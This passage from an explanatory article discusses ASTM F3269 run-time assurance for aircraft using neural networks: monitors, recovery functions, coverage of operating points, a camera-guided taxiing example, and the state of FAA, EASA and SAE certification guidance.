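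ASTM recommends, but does not require, that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent rapid switching back and forth. It also advises them not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

### Equal assurance, and a monitor and fallback at every point

The assured parts must meet the assurance level that the complex function needs but can't meet itself. According to *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, if the complex function is critical enough to need level A, then the monitor, the switch, the input manager and the recovery function need level A too. The recovery function may perform less well than the complex function, for instance by flying a slower or rougher path, but it has to be safe wherever the complex function operates. Engineers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the German Aerospace Center and Boeing helped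 write the paper, which explains the 2021 revision of the standard.

The other demand concerns *coverage*. An operating point is a combination of conditions such as speed, position, sensor range and weather. At each one, the designer needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery, and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the sets of points at which each recovery function provably works, and D₁, D₂ and so on the sets at which each monitor provably detects misbehaviour. The coverage is

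C = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ …),

which contains the points that at least one recovery function and at least one monitor can handle. ASTM requires designers to calculate this set and to ensure that nobody uses the system outside it. A designer who finds a gap can develop another monitor or recovery function, or close those points to operation.

Suppose an airport has 100 hours of taxiing. A satellite-based monitor works only with a good signal, and a braking fallback works only without ice. The hours divide as follows, using invented figures.

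| | No ice | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Good satellite signal | 72 hours, open | 8 hours, closed (no recovery) |
| Poor satellite signal | 18 hours, closed (no monitor) | 2 hours, closed (neither) |

The aircraft may taxi by camera for 72 hours. The network's performance during the other 28 hours does not affect coverage, which depends only on the assured parts.

The formula counts a point as covered if some monitor and some recovery function both work there, even if that monitor always raises its alarm too late for that recovery function. The word "suitable" in Nagarajan and colleagues' version excludes such pairs, as does ASTM's separate timing requirement, but a designer who only computed the formula would miss the problem.

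### A trusted source in each of the examples

The clearest worked example is the kind of ground-collision system that saved the student pilot's F-16, where the pilot is the complex function. ASTM notes that a pilot's licence is a form of pedigree but doesn't fully address every way a person can fail. The monitor returns control to the pilot when the aircraft's direction of travel is clear of nearby terrain. It gets its information from the aircraft's navigation system and a stored terrain map, neither of which a disoriented pilot can corrupt.

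Mike Vukas of the FAA contributed an autopilot that keeps learning in flight to improve its performance. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the run-time assurance system switches to a recovery function. The pilot is a further backup and can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. Whether a manoeuvre is unsafe typically depends on quantities such as bank angle or airspeed, which certified aircraft already measure with assured instruments, so the monitor does not need to evaluate what the autopilot has learned.

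The German Aerospace Center's example is a cargo drone that flies at low altitude over unpopulated land. A *geofence*, a boundary drawn on a map, separates this land from populated areas. If the drone crosses the boundary, the system ends the flight. The monitor needs only the drone's position relative to the fence, which a satellite receiver can supply.

| Example | Complex function | Quantity that the monitor checks | Likely trusted source | Recovery |
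|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-collision avoidance | Pilot | Path relative to the ground | Navigation system and terrain map | Automatic climb away from the ground |
| Learning autopilot | Adaptive software | Flight limits such as bank angle | Certified flight instruments | Simpler control, then the pilot |
| Cargo drone | Software flying the drone | Position relative to a boundary | Satellite navigation | End the flight |

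In all these cases, an existing instrument measures the safety-critical quantity independently of the complex function, so the monitor doesn't have to check whether the complex function's perception is correct.

### Applying the demands to a taxiing camera

The designer first has to decide what counts as the complex function. Nagarajan and colleagues say that run-time assurance can apply to sensing as well as to control, so the designer could treat the perception network alone as the complex function. The recovery function then has to replace the network's output with an assured estimate of the aircraft's position. The aircraft could steer by that estimate, so the network would add little. If the complex function also includes the controller, its output is a steering command, and the recovery function can simply brake, so the network is still useful for steering.

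An activation monitor is suitable as the safety monitor in some respects. Its software is short and deterministic because it looks up a pattern in a stored set. Engineers can write an exact requirement for it ("raise an alarm if the pattern is not in the set") and test it to any assurance level. The input manager can also check that the neuron values arrive on time and uncorrupted.

But ASTM requires the monitor to detect behaviour that indicates the aircraft will leave its safe state, and a correct lookup doesn't show that it does. On the digit network, the 2018 monitor missed nearly a third of the errors even at its strictest setting. The designer would have to name operating points at which the monitor is certain to detect a dangerous position error, or certain enough for the required level. Nobody has shown this for an activation monitor at any operating point, so an activation monitor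 adds nothing to the coverage. It could still run as an extra check beside an assured monitor, since ASTM allows several monitors that work in different ways. Collins Aerospace gave its familiarity check a similarly minor role.

The input manager's consistency check can't turn the network's estimate into assured data, because it can catch a sudden error but not a constant one. At 5 m/s, an aircraft can't move sideways by more than 0.5 m between images taken a tenth of a second apart, so the check rejects an estimate that jumps from 7.5 m to 1.5 m in that time. In the toy aircraft's failing run, however, the true offsets were 0, 5 and 7.5 m and the estimates were −6, −1 and 1.5 m, each 6 m too low. Both sequences rise by 5 m and then by 2.5 m, so a check that compares changes in the estimate with the aircraft's measured motion detects no discrepancy while the aircraft heads off the strip.

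Only an assured measurement of position can reveal this error, and the accuracy of that measurement determines how much of the operation remains possible. The earlier check of the toy aircraft's commands against a second instrument works for any limit r on that instrument's error. The monitor can accept a correction u if s + u is within 6 − r metres of zero, where s is the instrument's reading.

| Largest instrument error | Accepted values of s + u | Result |
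|---|---|---|
| 1 m | −5 to 5 m | A perfect network is never overruled |
| 3 m | −3 to 3 m | A perfect network is never overruled |
| 5 m | −1 to 1 m | The monitor can overrule even a perfect network |
| 7 m | none | The point is closed |

Satellite positions tend to be less accurate beside tall terminal buildings, where a camera would be most useful. Coverage excludes those points, so the network can run only where satellite positioning is already good. The network still improves accuracy in the open area. If the airport offers no assured position measurement, then even with good brakes the monitors' sets are empty and there is no coverage.

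The Collins system fits this scheme well. Its satellite, vision and inertial monitors correspond to ASTM's monitor subfunctions, and its selector to the *arbitrator* that ASTM requires when monitors may disagree. Coverage includes every point where at least one monitor works. The inertial monitor's share of that coverage is small because its error grows with time, and the vision monitor's share is uncertain because glare can mislead it too.

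Designers can also fill gaps by changing the operation. The cargo drone stays safe because its fence leaves room for error. A drone taxiing on a wide, empty apron could likewise use a boundary tens of metres away and a cheap receiver, but this doesn't work on a 16 m strip. Another option is to have a pilot look out of the window. ASTM allows a person to act as the recovery function, and the learning autopilot uses one as a backup. The pilot is then a trusted source for the aircraft's position, but only while watching, and pilots are less likely to watch the better the network performs.

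### The argument over partial credit

Coverage is all or nothing at each point, which seems wasteful when a developer has substantial evidence that a network is usually right. Nagarajan and colleagues adopt the view, from earlier work on autopilots for small aircraft, that the complex function need not be a complete black box. An authority could then give partial credit for development assurance that the developer has already carried out. This is compatible with ASTM's presentation of run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance or as something to combine with it.

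The argument for giving credit is strongest for evidence about how often the fallback has to act, because each activation is another chance for it to fail. If a network triggers the fallback once in 1,000 hours instead of once an hour, fallback failures are 1,000 times rarer, even with a perfect monitor.

Supporters could also point to how the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats software tools. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that an AI tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. The paper covers tools that approved organisations use, not equipment that steers aircraft, but it likewise ties the amount of evidence to the degree of reliance.

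Partial credit is harder to defend for a monitor that misses some violations. On large aircraft, the failure-rate targets for adjacent severity classes typically differ by a factor of 100. To justify moving a network down one class, a monitor would have to miss at most one violation in 100 in the conditions where violations occur. TaxiNet's guard cut the calculated chance of leaving the taxiway by a factor of just over two, which improves safety but would earn almost no credit.

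Partial credit also gives up one of the practice's main attractions, easy upgrades. ASTM wants developers to be able to upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, but this works only while the approval doesn't depend on that function. If the authority credits evidence that TaxiNet errs at most once in 1,000 hours, each retraining puts that evidence in doubt, and the developer has to collect it again.

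A reasonable compromise is to credit the network's error rate when calculating the risk from fallback activations, but not to accept it as compensation for gaps in coverage. At low assurance levels, an authority might also accept a monitor with a known, small miss rate, because ASTM's definition of "assured" sets no detection rate and leaves the acceptable rigour to the safety assessment.

### What authorities have accepted so far

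The 2017 edition expressed the hope that manufacturers would use the practice as a *means of compliance*, an agreed way of showing that a design meets the rules. The 2021 edition is more guarded. It says that no accepted formal guidance existed at the time for certifying commercial drones with complex functions, and that the practice is expected to provide a way to accept functions that have been hard to certify. Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have formally accepted the practice as a general means of compliance since then. ASTM still lists the 2021 edition as active, and it appears to be the latest.

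The FAA's proposed Part 108, a rule for drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight, could change this, because makers would show compliance through consensus standards that the FAA approves (Flying, *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*). ASTM's subcommittee for F3269 began revising another of its drone practices, F3478, in June 2025 with Part 108 in mind, according to ASTM's *Revision of F3478-20 Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability* (2025). *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent the final rule for government review on 10 July 2026, when its text was not yet public. Approval of F3269 under that rule would help drone makers first, but it wouldn't settle the case of an airliner that taxis by camera.

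For learned components in general, the FAA has published a plan rather than a method. AINonline's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) describes the plan, which the FAA says is meant to set principles and priorities for assuring the safety of AI. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the agency also planned a policy statement for late 2024 asking applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a certification path early.

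Research for the FAA continues alongside the plan, though the two reports described here are not FAA guidance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, which covers work from 2021 to 2024, assesses run-time assurance among other ways of reducing risk. A report by Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE develops an approach based on *overarching properties*. Instead of following a fixed development process, an applicant argues that a system has the right intended behaviour, carries it out correctly and has no unacceptable side effects.

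NASA researchers have gone furthest in listing what an applicant could submit about the network itself. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) covers networks that train offline on labelled data and don't change in service. The evidence it lists includes requirements, data quality, performance on unseen inputs, robustness to small changes, and checks that the network still behaves the same on the aircraft's computer. The researchers want developers to bound the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and its performance in use. Developers can't know performance in use in advance, so they have to estimate it from test data.

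Agogino and colleagues don't say how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality, and leave that to a future revision. They also find that developers can't readily trace requirements through to the data for functions such as perception, or relate the usual performance measures, such as TaxiNet's mean error, to safety objectives.

In Europe, EASA's March 2024 concept paper gives guidance on AI that assists people and AI that acts under human oversight. A camera-based system that steers the aircraft while a pilot supervises would probably fall into the second group, and one that taxis the aircraft unsupervised would fall outside both. EASA's newer texts are proposals, including detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness from November 2025 and a draft third issue of the concept paper from June 2026. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports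 that EASA planned a further proposal in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

The most specific text is a draft by SAE International and EUROCAE, ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, which sets out a development process for aircraft systems with machine learning. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft to outside comment in August 2025. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026. The committee's published taxonomy, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), states that it offers no guidance.

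The draft's limits affect monitors as well as networks. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, its first issue covers only networks that learn offline from labelled data, and developers can't use it for anything above level C. If an airline wanted a camera network to guide a landing, the network would probably need a higher level. The draft couldn't be used to assure it directly, so run-time assurance would be more promising. But the monitor would have to meet the level the network would otherwise need. If the monitor is learned, like *TRIM* or the autoencoder of Sinha and colleagues, the draft couldn't be used to assure it either. An authority might also regard an activation monitor's stored patterns as learned, because a program derives them from training images.

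| Text | Status | Use for a taxiing camera |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269, 2021 edition | Published, active | Architecture and coverage rules, with no general acceptance apparent |
| FAA roadmap, 2024 | Published plan | Principles only |
| NASA report, 2024 | Published research | Kinds of evidence, without thresholds |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2, 2024 | Published guidance | AI with a supervising human |
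| EASA specifications (NPA 2025-07) | **Draft** | Proposed trustworthiness requirements |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3, 2026 | **Draft** | Proposed further guidance |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | **Draft** at last report | Development process for networks up to level C |

In practice, an applicant with a camera-guided aircraft still has to agree on an approval route with the authority before submitting evidence. The 2017 edition already stressed that the two should agree on which consensus standards to use. The authority can use existing methods to judge a case built on an assured position source, a tested fallback and a map of the closed points. If the applicant instead offers an activation monitor and a good accuracy score, the authority has to decide how much evidence is enough, and no published text yet answers that for perception.
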